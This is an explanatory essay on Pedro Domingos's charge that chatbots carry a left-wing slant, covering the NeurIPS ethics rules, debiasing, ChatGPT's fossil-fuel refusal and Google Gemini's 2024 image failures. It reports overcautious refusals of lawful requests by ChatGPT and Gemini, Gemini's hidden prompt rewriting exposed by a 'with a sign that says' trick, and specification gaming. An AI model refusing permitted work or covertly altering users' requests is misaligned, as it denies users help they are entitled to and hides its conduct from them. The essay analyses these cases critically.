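# Pedro Domingos on political bias in chatbots and the 2024 Google Gemini image controversy

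## Who is Pedro Domingos, and how did his complaint about politics in AI begin?

Pedro Domingos, born in Lisbon in 1965, is a machine-learning researcher and professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. Since 2020 he has argued in public that progressives are building their politics into artificial intelligence. He first objected to "debiasing", which means altering data, an algorithm or its output to reduce unfair differences between groups. He later turned to chatbots, posting about ChatGPT and about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The wider dispute reached a mass audience in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Founding Fathers and Nazi-era soldiers. Critics of "woke AI", who use "woke" to describe progressive views on race, gender and identity, took the pictures as proof of their complaint.

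Domingos was an AI researcher before he began complaining about politics in the field. His best-known technical work is the Markov logic network, which combines logic with probability. A rule in ordinary logic admits no exceptions, so a single smoker with a non-smoking friend refutes "friends of smokers smoke". A Markov logic network gives each rule a numerical weight, so a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. His book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) explained machine learning to general readers. The Allen School, his university's computer science department, credited him with more than 200 technical papers when he won a major research prize (*Professor Pedro Domingos receives IJCAI John McCarthy Award*, 2019). The CV he keeps online dates his emeritus status to 2020 and lists a 1989–90 job building an AI system to select personnel for the Portuguese Army.

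### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the leading conference in machine learning. For 2020 its organisers added ethics to the rules for submitted papers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of their work's potential "broader impact", covering its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Those grounds included methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias", and work whose primary purpose was harm or injury.

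The impact statement was the milder of the two rules. In answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said it would not reject a paper solely over that section, and that authors could write that the discussion did not apply if their work was very theoretical or general. Under the ethics review, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the ordinary reviewers would judge a paper on its technical contribution alone, but a paper flagged for an ethical concern would also need approval from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics. Thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went through this process in the first year. The organisers rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset, according to their own report, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board*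 (2021) quotes at length.

Domingos called the rejections "alarming" on Twitter in December 2020. The Seattle technology site GeekWire reported that he asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in the reviews, and since when scientific conferences had policed the ethics of technical papers. He later wrote in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* that the policy used "ideological litmus tests" to limit what researchers could publish.

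Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, answered that "folks like him lack the humility" to admit they have no skill in qualitative work. She wrote that qualitative methods are rigorous and that ethical assessment can generalise. Her answer addresses whether ethics reviewers can have real expertise, but not Domingos's question of whether experts who share a politics would notice its effect on their judgement.

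The argument soon spread to the conference's name and AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. It became a bitter exchange between Domingos and Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who had led a petition to rename the conference. Anandkumar later apologized publicly and closed her Twitter account. Domingos said he faced no formal professional consequences.

The leaders of his department, the Allen School, responded in a public statement that GeekWire printed in full. They objected to Domingos "belittling individuals and downplaying valid concerns over ethics in AI", and to his use of the word "deranged". They granted that a potential for harm does not necessarily negate the value of a line of research, but said that every researcher must consider that potential. They also asked him to make clear that he tweeted as an individual. Ed Lazowska, who signed the statement, told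 GeekWire that Domingos was within his rights to tweet and that the school wanted to distance itself from his views. Domingos said the school was "cowering before the Twitter mob" and should have defended his right to speak. Oren Etzioni, another emeritus professor there, said that attention to the ethical impact of research was "absolutely essential", but found it hard to dispute what Domingos had observed about online attacks.

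Data from the next year's conference bear on whether the original worry was sound. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers had flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had any ethical issue. Two committees also independently reviewed 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 and the other's flagged 22, but both groups flagged only three of the same papers.

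That is poor agreement, and it undermines Chowdhury's confidence, but inconsistency does not by itself show ideological bias. Concerns about discrimination, bias or fairness accounted for 34 flags, fewer than privacy and security (51) or harmful applications (52). The organisers rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds that year, and eventually accepted all eight that they had held back subject to conditions. The four rejections of 2020 are harder to judge. The blogger at Computational Complexity, who had once proposed an ethics board for his own field, wrote that without seeing the process he could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. He added that there is "a fine line" between enforcing ethics and rejecting papers for unwelcome results.

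The rules have since changed, partly in the direction Domingos wanted. The NeurIPS (2026) author handbook no longer requires a section on broader impacts, though authors must complete a checklist that covers societal harm. Ethics reviewers now only advise, and the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers says that the main reviewers and chairs decide on acceptance, with ethical rejection reserved for rare, gross violations. But the field moved away from him on impact statements. In 2020 he had called NeurIPS an outlier for demanding them, and ICML (2026), the other big general machine learning conference, now has a policy on them too.

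### "Debiasing" as adding bias

Domingos set out the broader case that same December in the Spectator article *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). The article begins with conference rules, but its central argument is about what a learning algorithm is.

Domingos begins by arguing that a machine-learning algorithm is essentially a complicated formula that knows nothing about race, gender or class, and can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b can. He grants that both data and data scientists can be biased, and that people can write an algorithm by hand to do whatever they want. Even so, he thinks algorithms are more objective than human judges and make better decisions, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

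If the formula has no bias to remove, Domingos argues, then "debiasing" it adds a preference for particular groups and makes the algorithm worse at its job. A credit-card company that insists on accepting equal numbers of women and men may have to turn down more qualified applicants, and a parole system that requires proportional releases by race may free more dangerous people. He also attacks proposals to ban every variable that correlates with race or gender. So many useful variables do that a ban would make machine learning nearly impossible. He argues that it would also defeat its own purpose, because those variables allow decisions to rest on something other than race or gender. For example, a lender that may not look at income loses a way to judge applicants by their means.

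The last step in Domingos's argument is political. Algorithms already choose search results, job candidates and the voters that campaigns contact, so whoever adjusts them can impose a "militantly liberal" society "by the back door". He complains that conservatives have hardly noticed.

Domingos says confidently that debiasing makes algorithms perform worse, but he cites no study to support this, and his credit and parole cases are hypothetical. In both cases he also assumes that debiasing means forcing equal outcomes on groups. Some people do use the word that way, but others mean finding and correcting distortion in the data, and his most careful critic concentrated on this second meaning.

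### Gelman's reply

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed the article in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, a post on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He set the politics aside and addressed the formula. He wrote that nobody claims "ax + b" is biased in itself, but if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. The formula can also "launder" the bias, because a number that comes out of a computer looks impartial.

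Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court scores defendants for risk with the formula ax + b, where x is the number of recorded arrests, a = 10 and b = 5. Two people have behaved in exactly the same way, but police patrol the second one's neighbourhood far more heavily, so the first has 2 recorded arrests and the second has 4. The first scores 10 × 2 + 5 = 25 and the second scores 10 × 4 + 5 = 45. The formula treats both records identically, as Domingos says it would, but the scores differ by 20 points even though the two people did the same things.

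Gelman proposes subtracting the bias from x before using it. Without the 2 surplus arrests, the second person also scores 25, so debiasing can remove all of the bias without adding any. But Gelman acknowledges that people seldom know how large a bias is. Subtracting only 1 arrest leaves a gap of 10 points. Subtracting 3 creates a gap of 10 points against the first person, and subtracting 4 makes that gap 20, as large as the original. In this example, then, a correction reduces the gap if it is smaller than twice the true bias and widens it if it is larger.

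Gelman thinks Domingos is half right on this point. Bias depends on the setting, and the same score can favour a group in one place and count against it in another. In a town where police patrol evenly, the 2-arrest correction produces a new 20-point error. Gelman concludes that attempts to debias "can make things worse", both directly and by adding another input that may itself be biased. He compares them to Keynesian interventions in an economy, which can help or harm but complicate the system either way.

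Gelman objects to the other half because he thinks Domingos is too confident in existing algorithms. People designed the credit and parole systems and chose what to feed them, often through political processes, so the systems were not neutral before progressives got involved. Gelman called the article "ridiculously simplistic", though he respected its concern about political involvement.

If the court in the same invented case checks its scores against future arrests, the corrected score may well look less accurate, because heavy patrols will keep producing arrests in the second neighbourhood. But the corrected score is a more accurate guide to people's actual conduct. Whether debiasing makes an algorithm "worse" therefore depends on what the algorithm is for, and on whether anyone has measured that or only a stand-in, such as arrests.

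One of Gelman's readers defended Domingos, saying that by "algorithm" he meant only the instructions (multiply by a, add b), not the finished system with its data. His claim is true in that sense, but that doesn't help someone whom the finished system has turned down for a loan.

### Where choices enter a chatbot

The distinction between a blind procedure and the choices around it matters even more for chatbots, which later became Domingos's main subject. Developers build a chatbot in stages, and The Dispatch describes most of them plainly in an opinion article on the Gemini controversy.

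A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given "Tom Brady threw the", it should rate "football" as a more likely next word than "pineapple". The training procedure contains nothing about politics, just as the formula ax + b contains nothing about race. But the developer has already decided which text to collect and which to filter out, and the text contains the opinions of the people who wrote it. A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues a passage the way text on the internet would, and may respond to a question with more questions.

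Fine-tuning makes the model useful by training it further on chosen examples or ratings, which shape how it answers. Staff or contractors may write example answers for it to imitate. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and further training rewards the kinds of answer they preferred. The developer picks the raters and writes their guidelines. If the raters find one side's way of putting things more reasonable, the model can pick up that preference even if nobody chose a political line. The Dispatch's article argues that Google's largely left-leaning staff shaped Gemini in this way, but it infers this from Gemini's answers and concedes that the cause could be accident or design.

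After training, the developer can still add standing instructions, which are sent to the model with each conversation and are not normally visible to users. These are the easiest choices to change because new instructions take effect without retraining. A chatbot's refusals to do what a user asks can come from fine-tuning, the standing instructions or a separate filter. In each case, someone has to decide what the chatbot should refuse. The Dispatch reports that Gemini would not draft a job advertisement for an oil company.

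Companies such as OpenAI and Google generally keep their base models private. An outsider who finds a political slant in one of their chatbots therefore cannot simply compare it with the untuned version to see how much of the slant came from the internet and how much the company added.

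## Why does Domingos say that chatbots are tuned to serve the left?

On 28 December 2022, four weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Domingos shared on Twitter an attempt to get the chatbot to write a ten-paragraph argument "for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness". ChatGPT refused, replying that promoting fossil fuels "goes against my programming" and that their use damages the environment and contributes to climate change. Domingos commented, "ChatGPT is a woke parrot." Calling a language model a parrot is a common insult, implying that it repeats patterns in its training text without understanding them.

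He explained his view the next month in emails to The College Fix, a conservative news site about American universities. He said the original ChatGPT "was more neutral", but OpenAI had "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology", which he called disgraceful. He said people should know that such systems can be "political tools to manipulate them", and should demand apolitical ones. He expected the problem to grow as AI spread. He said the left was "going all out to make AI its tool (just like Xi Jinping)", and conservatives needed to recognize this.

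Domingos had made much the same appeal to conservatives in his 2020 article on debiasing. The host of The Peerless Review connects the two complaints in the notes to *Episode 14*, a podcast interview with Domingos, describing him as a critic of "woke/DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) that enters the technology sector "under the banner of 'ethics'".

Domingos accused OpenAI of something closer to propaganda than censorship. He did not use the word "censorship" in the post or in the remarks that The College Fix quotes. Other critics use it, and so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when he answered them.

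### The argument, step by step

Put in order, what he told The College Fix comes to this:

1. The original version of ChatGPT was more neutral.
2. OpenAI deliberately retrained it.
3. The retraining made it follow left-wing ideology.
4. A system trained in this way can serve as a political tool for manipulating its users.
5. Users should therefore demand that AI systems be apolitical.

The refusal is the only evidence he offered, and it is relevant mainly to the claim about left-wing ideology. Many people think we should use more fossil fuels, and it is lawful to argue for that, but ChatGPT treated the argument as something it must not write. That looks like one side's idea of what is acceptable. Also asking for an essay in favour of using less fossil fuel would have made a much better test. If ChatGPT had refused both requests, the more likely explanation would be that it avoids writing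 political persuasion of any kind.

Fortune (2023) reported a pair of this sort from February 2023, when users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump, saying it could only "provide neutral and informative answers". This is better evidence of uneven treatment because only the politician changed. But it is a single pair, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

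Domingos gave no support for his claim that ChatGPT had once been more neutral. To show a change, he would have needed an older version's answer to the same request. It is also unclear which version he meant, since OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT before releasing it. The base model would be less likely to refuse, but that would not make it neutral.

The accusation depends mostly on the word "deliberately". OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT on purpose, as every chatbot maker does, but that doesn't show that it wanted a left-wing result. If the company told its raters to mark down misleading claims about climate change, for example, the model might learn to refuse anything favourable to fossil fuels, even though nobody had asked for that. ChatGPT's mention of its "programming" can't settle the question, because a chatbot generates statements about itself in the same way as the rest of its text and has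 no record of what its developers intended.

The American Mind's *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023), by a self-described "friendly critic" of the right, separates three questions: what the charge of wokeness means, whether it is true and, if so, why. Domingos had some evidence that the charge was true and went straight to explaining why.

His comparison with Xi Jinping suggests what evidence of a political motive would look like. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that censors can also use alignment methods, and they describe the Chinese case in detail. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Domingos pointed to no comparable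 instruction at OpenAI.

Ball and Hackemann also report political omissions that developers may never have intended. Researchers have found that Western models leave out some subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the available training text.

### Refusing, slanting and withholding

Complaints about woke AI often fail to distinguish between refusing a request, slanting an answer and withholding a fact. A chatbot asked about coal might refuse to answer, argue more persuasively against coal than for it, or explain coal's effect on the climate without mentioning the homes it heated.

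Users can easily notice a refusal and look elsewhere for what is missing. Slanted or incomplete answers are much better suited to changing people's minds without their knowledge, but the exchange Domingos shared contains no essay to examine for slant, only a short statement about the harm fossil fuels do. Ball and Hackemann use "censorship" for making information inaccessible and "manipulation" for distorting what users perceive, often without their noticing. By those definitions, the exchange is closer to censorship than to the manipulation Domingos alleged.

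Adam Ellwanger, a professor of rhetoric whom The College Fix interviewed for the same article, suggested how the manipulation might work. He said that people trust these systems to be neutral, so they mistake the programmers' radical views for the consensus and see no need to think further. That is plausible, and it would make even a mild slant matter. But he was predicting how users would respond, and the article gives no evidence that anyone's opinions had changed.

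Four days before Domingos's post, Elon Musk made a different accusation, warning of "great danger in training an AI to lie". The College Fix presents this as a response to ChatGPT's refusals over fossil fuels, so people were already discussing the issue when Domingos took it up. However, a chatbot that declines to argue a case has not said anything false.

Altman's reply also concerned false statements. He tweeted that much of what people took for censorship was "us trying to stop it from making up random facts". He called the system "incredibly limited" and promised to use feedback to improve it. If he was right, many refusals that looked ideological came from efforts to reduce fabrication. A developer may train a model to decline more often for that reason, and the model will then decline some political requests.

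This explanation fits the fossil-fuel case badly. ChatGPT's refusal cited only environmental harm, which suggests that it came from training to avoid harmful content, although a ten-paragraph essay does give a chatbot plenty of room to invent statistics. Altman left room for exceptions, since he said only that "a lot" of the supposed censorship was an attempt to stop ChatGPT from making things up. He also didn't deny that ChatGPT was biased. According to an article on the Rochester Institute of Technology's website, he repeatedly tweeted about trying to fix its bias. If Altman meant it, the tweets support Domingos's view that ChatGPT had a slant but count against his view that OpenAI wanted one.

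By 2026, some conservatives were worried about AI companies refusing to serve whole groups of customers. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, warned that companies able to deny tools to lawful groups with disfavoured views could "tilt markets, speech, and politics". A company could do this even if its chatbot's answers were perfectly balanced.

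### Anthropic and its "constitution"

David Sacks, while he was the White House's "AI czar", made a similar charge against Anthropic, the other chatbot maker Domingos has posted about, accusing it of pushing liberal ideology (Fortune, 2025). He also said that it had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" by supporting state laws on AI (Fortune, 2026). He called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Much of his complaint was therefore about lobbying, which is poor evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude.

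Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a long public statement. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he promised that the company's models were not politically biased, that it was committed to American leadership in AI, and that it supported start-ups. Anthropic also published a method for measuring political bias, with results that favoured its own model.

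Amodei answers the claim that the finished chatbot is left-wing, but not the claim that Anthropic deliberately trains values into its model, which the company openly says it does. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character", instead of hard-coding a list of rules. Critics still have to show that these values are left-wing, or that the training makes Claude's answers left-wing.

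Sibarium's article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon focuses on Anthropic's ethicists, who shape its chatbot. Asking who they are is reasonable, since their choices affect many users. But the remark in the headline is a position in moral philosophy that people on both the left and the right hold.

### The same charge from the other direction

Critics who fear the right also worry that companies use alignment to control what people can read. Mona Wang, who researches digital surveillance and online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, an engineer who used to work on language models at Microsoft, wrote *AI Alignment Is Censorship* soon after Trump returned to office. They begin by imagining that ChatGPT refuses to help someone who urgently needs abortion care.

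They call it censorship when a government or company deliberately keeps some material out of an information system. In their view, all alignment is censorship because it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. They accept that censorship is not always objectionable, but it bothers them that the word "alignment" makes this control sound benign, and that researchers studying the dangers of AI mostly consider runaway models and malicious users while neglecting the companies and governments in charge.

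The definition is so broad that refusing to explain bomb-making counts as censorship just as refusing to praise oil does, so calling a refusal censorship does not by itself show that it was wrong. The definition also requires intent, so ChatGPT's fossil-fuel refusal would not count if it was an accident of training.

Wang and Göksel also offer a commercial reason for excessive refusals. Section 230, an American law, largely protects social media platforms from liability for what their users post. Chatbot makers argue, for copyright purposes, that they produce content themselves, which may leave them without that protection and give them a reason to refuse too much. For example, Instagram carries lock-picking diagrams, but ChatGPT would not supply them. Legal caution explains refusals about lock-picking better than refusals about fossil fuels, since an essay in favour of oil exposes nobody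 to a lawsuit. A company might still refuse to produce such an essay for fear of bad publicity.

Like Domingos, they expect the problem to grow. They add that developers train new models partly on text that older models generated, so a restriction in one model can pass to the next and become harder to remove.

Ball and Hackemann's main Western example of deliberate political tuning is a chatbot tuned to the right. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his chatbot, Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because its standing instructions had changed. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Musk had stated his purpose publicly, which is the kind of evidence Domingos lacked for OpenAI. But the results went well beyond that purpose,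 which is a reason to be careful about inferring a company's intentions from its chatbot's answers.

Neither pair of authors starts from Domingos's politics, but Ball and Hackemann share his fear that a few people will use these systems to control opinion. They still want alignment research to continue because they think it prevents serious harm, including help for criminals and conversations that have contributed to suicides. They also want researchers to take more seriously the impact statements that conferences require, which Domingos attacked in 2020 as a channel for ideology.

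### What would an apolitical chatbot do?

A chatbot could meet the demand that AI be apolitical by writing a good case for either side of a political question, or by staying out of politics altogether. A chatbot that stayed out of politics would refuse to write the fossil-fuel essay, as ChatGPT did, so Domingos's complaint makes sense only if he wants chatbots to argue either side.

Keeping chatbots out of politics also has drawbacks. Wang and Göksel quote an instruction OpenAI gave ChatGPT in the months before the 2024 US election, telling it to refuse general questions about registration, ballots and polling places. The instruction's wording favoured neither party, but it withheld plain facts that voters needed.

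Some liberals, as well as conservatives, want AI to be even-handed. Shi, who calls himself "very liberal", says in the article on RIT's website that AI "needs to be neutral towards politics, race and gender". He thought more balanced training data could in theory correct the bias easily, and worried more that human intervention might become too political in either direction. Chinmay Hegde, an engineering academic quoted in the same article, was less hopeful, saying "We don't know how to solve the bias removal."

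Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality would look like. They recommend a variety of competing models, similar to a varied press. Someone whose chatbot refused to make the case for fossil fuels could then ask another one. Competition would help less if the chatbot made the case but left out the best arguments, unless the user thought to compare its answer with another chatbot's.

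## What went wrong with Gemini's images, and does it bear Domingos out?

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot it had previously called Bard. Within three weeks the company had stopped it from drawing people and apologised. The episode gave critics of "woke AI" a much better example than a chatbot's refusal to write an essay on fossil fuels, because Google's own chief executive agreed that some of the answers were biased. Domingos's remarks about the episode are poorly documented, and his posts on other subjects don't show what he thought of it, but it is relevant to the argument he had already made about ChatGPT.

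### From launch to apology

Complaints began to spread on X on 20 February, and by the next day users had made a game of trying to get Gemini to produce a picture of a white person. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". Another user wrote that asking for more historically accurate Founding Fathers made the pictures even less accurate.

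In one viral example described by The Washington Post, an X user asked Gemini for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" and got four men in colonial-era clothes: a Native American in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man. The same user asked for "an image of a pope" and got an Indian woman and a Black man. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got almost no white ones, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*.

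Some of these pictures were more wrong than others. The Founding Fathers were real people whose appearance we know. But "a pope" need not be a historical one, and The Washington Post pointed out that several contenders to succeed Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. The Catholic Church does bar women from the office.

Google first responded on 21 February, saying that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world use Gemini, but that it was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep varying the people in open-ended requests, such as one for a person walking a dog, and would adjust Gemini for historical ones. The next day Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's official explanation in *Gemini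 image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) and promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then told staff in a memo that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He called this "completely unacceptable". According to NPR (2024), he promised structural changes, a better process for launching products, and more "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

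Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "We definitely messed up on the image generation" in a video that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported on 4 March in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*. He thought the cause was mostly a lack of thorough testing, and said Gemini was already at least 80% better on the cases Google had covered. By then investors had sold off $90 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, about 5% of the company's value.

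Google eventually restored the feature. On its product page for a later image model, Imagen 4, the company invites users to put themselves into other places, outfits and decades.

### How a request became a picture

Gemini passed each request for a picture to a separate image generator, Imagen 2. A developer can change the request before it reaches the generator, a step called prompt rewriting that the user normally doesn't see.

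The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* lists a portrait of a 17th-century physicist among the requests that went wrong. When a user types that request, a rewriting step adds a description of the person, so Imagen 2 receives something like "a portrait of a 17th-century physicist who is a South Asian woman". Imagen 2 cannot distinguish the user's words from Google's, so it follows the whole text and draws a South Asian woman in 17th-century clothes. The rewriting step may add a different description for the next picture.

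Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions about its method, and Raghavan wrote only of "tuning". So the added words in this example are invented, but there is some evidence that Gemini worked this way. Users found that if they ended a request with the unfinished phrase "with a sign that says", whatever Gemini added to the end of the request appeared on the sign. In one reported case, a request for a historically accurate medieval English king produced a sign reading "black african".

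Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that prompt rewriting was one of two likely explanations. The other was re-ranking, in which Gemini might generate ten pictures, sort them by skin tone and show the four with the darkest-skinned people. But re-ranking could have little effect on the physicist's race unless Imagen 2 had already drawn some physicists who weren't white.

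The viral pictures are poor evidence of how often this happened. Suppose the rewriting step picked one of five ethnic labels at random for each picture, and one of the five was "white". The chance that a set of four pictures would contain no white person is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With thousands of people trying, even a random choice that treated every group equally would have produced many startling screenshots on X.

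Users who said Gemini could not draw white people at all were exaggerating. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked it for images of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a few others, and Gemini did include white people. But chance does not explain why Gemini refused some users who explicitly asked for white people.

### Why developers add such a step

Image generators learn from pictures and captions that developers collect from the web, mostly from American and European sites. They tend to draw whatever appears most often with a word on those sites, and the result can be more lopsided than reality. The Washington Post had asked Stable Diffusion XL, a generator then widely available, for a person receiving social services, and it drew only non-white people, most with dark skin. Yet 63% of Americans receiving food stamps were white and 27% were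 Black, according to the census data then available.

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem in July 2022 by making a change to its DALL-E generator, "applied at the system level". When a user asked for a person without specifying race or gender, the pictures would now better reflect the world's population. The Washington Post explained that companies typically adopt such rules after bad publicity, because they cost much less than cleaning up billions of training images. Mitchell would prefer companies to fix the data.

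There is also a commercial reason to show a variety of people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or what sort of person they expect to see, so offering several kinds raises the chance that one will suit them. Even Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine that mocked Gemini as "ultra-woke", guessed that the engineers had wanted to guard against a bias towards white people and men in the training material.

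These are good reasons to vary the people in a picture of someone walking a dog, but they don't apply to the 17th-century physicist. Physicists then were overwhelmingly European men, so there is no error to correct when a generator draws them that way. Gelman had allowed for cases like this in his reply to Domingos.

### Google's two explanations

Raghavan blamed two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and had refused some harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. He added that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

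The explanation about range convincingly accounts for the physicist, the Founding Fathers and the words on the king's sign, but it doesn't explain why Google launched the feature with such a foreseeable flaw. Adding ethnic labels to requests for people, whatever the context, is likely to produce inaccurate images of George Washington. A handful of historical requests would have revealed the problem. Either nobody at Google tried them, as Brin's remark about testing suggests, or somebody saw the results and did not stop the launch.

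The explanation about caution is much weaker. If Gemini had only become too cautious about race, it should have refused requests for Black or Asian people as often as requests for white people. But Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, reports that Gemini refused requests for strictly white people, and Raghavan did not explain why it was more cautious about those requests.

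The refusals could have an innocent explanation. If Gemini's training examples of what to refuse included many racist requests for all-white groups, it might have learned to treat the word "white" as a warning sign. That is a guess, and it would still mean that nobody had checked what happened when a user swapped one race for another. Platformer took Google's early statement as a strong hint that the refusals were "a bug rather than a policy choice". Platformer may well have been right, but Google was in so much trouble that it was unlikely to say the refusals were policy even if they were.

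### Was it ideology?

Many critics blamed Google's politics or its culture. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and said Krawczyk was "a big part" of the reason. The investor Paul Graham blamed Google's "bureaucratic corporate culture", and the technology newsletter Stratechery concluded that Google's culture was a bigger problem for it in AI than its business model. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), several former employees said the company put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. One remembered "policing my own actions and language" at work every day.

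Some went further and said Google had done it on purpose. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) called the failure "deliberately engineered" rather than an unnoticed bug. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* used Google's technical paper on Gemini to argue that the fine-tuning was ideological.

Critics are right that Google chose to vary the people in its pictures, as Raghavan openly said. But it doesn't follow that Google wanted the pictures it got. Showing Black and Asian soldiers in Hitler's army serves no obvious progressive cause, and the pictures offended people on the left as well as the right. A careless rule explains them better than a plan does. The refusals, however, could easily have come from a preference among Google's staff about which requests count as offensive.

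The argument from culture is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the result. If employees were afraid to criticise anything to do with diversity, a tester who saw an Indian pope might have kept quiet. That would explain how such an obvious problem survived until launch, and it is compatible with Brin's complaint about testing. But the former employees' accounts of working at Google don't show that anyone on the Gemini team noticed the problem and was afraid to mention it. Google was also in a hurry to catch up with OpenAI, and a rushed launch would have had much the same result.

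Brin conceded that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", and said the lean was not intentional. This concession matters more to Domingos than the pictures do. Brin added that any chatbot, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, will produce things that "feel far left" if people test it deeply enough. If that is true, Google's culture cannot be the whole explanation, since Musk's company presumably doesn't share it. But Brin had an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no examples.

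### Or a badly specified goal?

Mitchell argued in posts at the time that Gemini had failed to distinguish between different uses. Someone who wants a historical scene needs accuracy, while someone who wants an imaginary or generic one may be happy with variety. On her view, a good system would work out which the user wants, follow any explicit request and refuse only what is harmful. This is the best account of the physicist example, and it suggests that the chatbot should check whether the setting already determines what the people should look like before it changes a request. But it can't explain the refusals, because a user who asks for a white veterinarian has made the intended use clear.

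The Algorithmic Bridge, whose author writes from Spain and wanted to set aside America's culture war, described the images as an example of "specification gaming". Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Google asked for diversity, and Gemini produced diverse images everywhere, including where diversity made no sense.

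That describes the result well, but the term may make Google look better than it should. Specification gaming usually means that a system pursuing a goal has found a loophole, as when a player exploits a flaw in the rules of a game. If Google simply told Gemini to add ethnic labels to requests, then Gemini was following a bad instruction rather than exploiting a loophole. The term fits better if human raters rewarded diverse pictures during fine-tuning and the model carried that preference too far. The Algorithmic Bridge suspected that Google had used both methods.

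Both accounts leave room for a political objection. The Algorithmic Bridge itself says that prioritizing diversity is a design decision that people can challenge. A badly written rule can also reflect its writers' politics, so showing that Google made a technical mistake does not show that its politics were irrelevant.

The episode also prompted an argument about the word "alignment". Krawczyk had described the corrections as "part of the alignment process", according to Blaze News. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that people had "coopted" the word "to mean systems that scold users". He objected because the word originally referred to the problem of making a powerful AI do what its makers intend. Gemini was misaligned in that older sense if Google was telling the truth about its intentions.

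### Which of Domingos's premises does it support?

Of Domingos's claims, the Gemini episode most strongly supports his 2020 warning that "debiasing" makes algorithms worse. Google tried to correct a bias and produced a generator that could not reliably draw the Founding Fathers. His article had offered only hypothetical cases, and Gemini was a real one. But the harm done by one crude correction doesn't show that every correction will do harm.

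The Gemini episode also supports part of his complaint that OpenAI had deliberately retrained ChatGPT to follow left-wing ideology. Google deliberately built a preference about race into its product, and users could not see how it worked. This makes it more plausible that other companies do similar things. But it is not direct evidence about OpenAI, and it does little to strengthen or weaken his accusation about motive. Google wanted variety for at least partly commercial reasons, and there is no public evidence that it wanted to spread an ideology.

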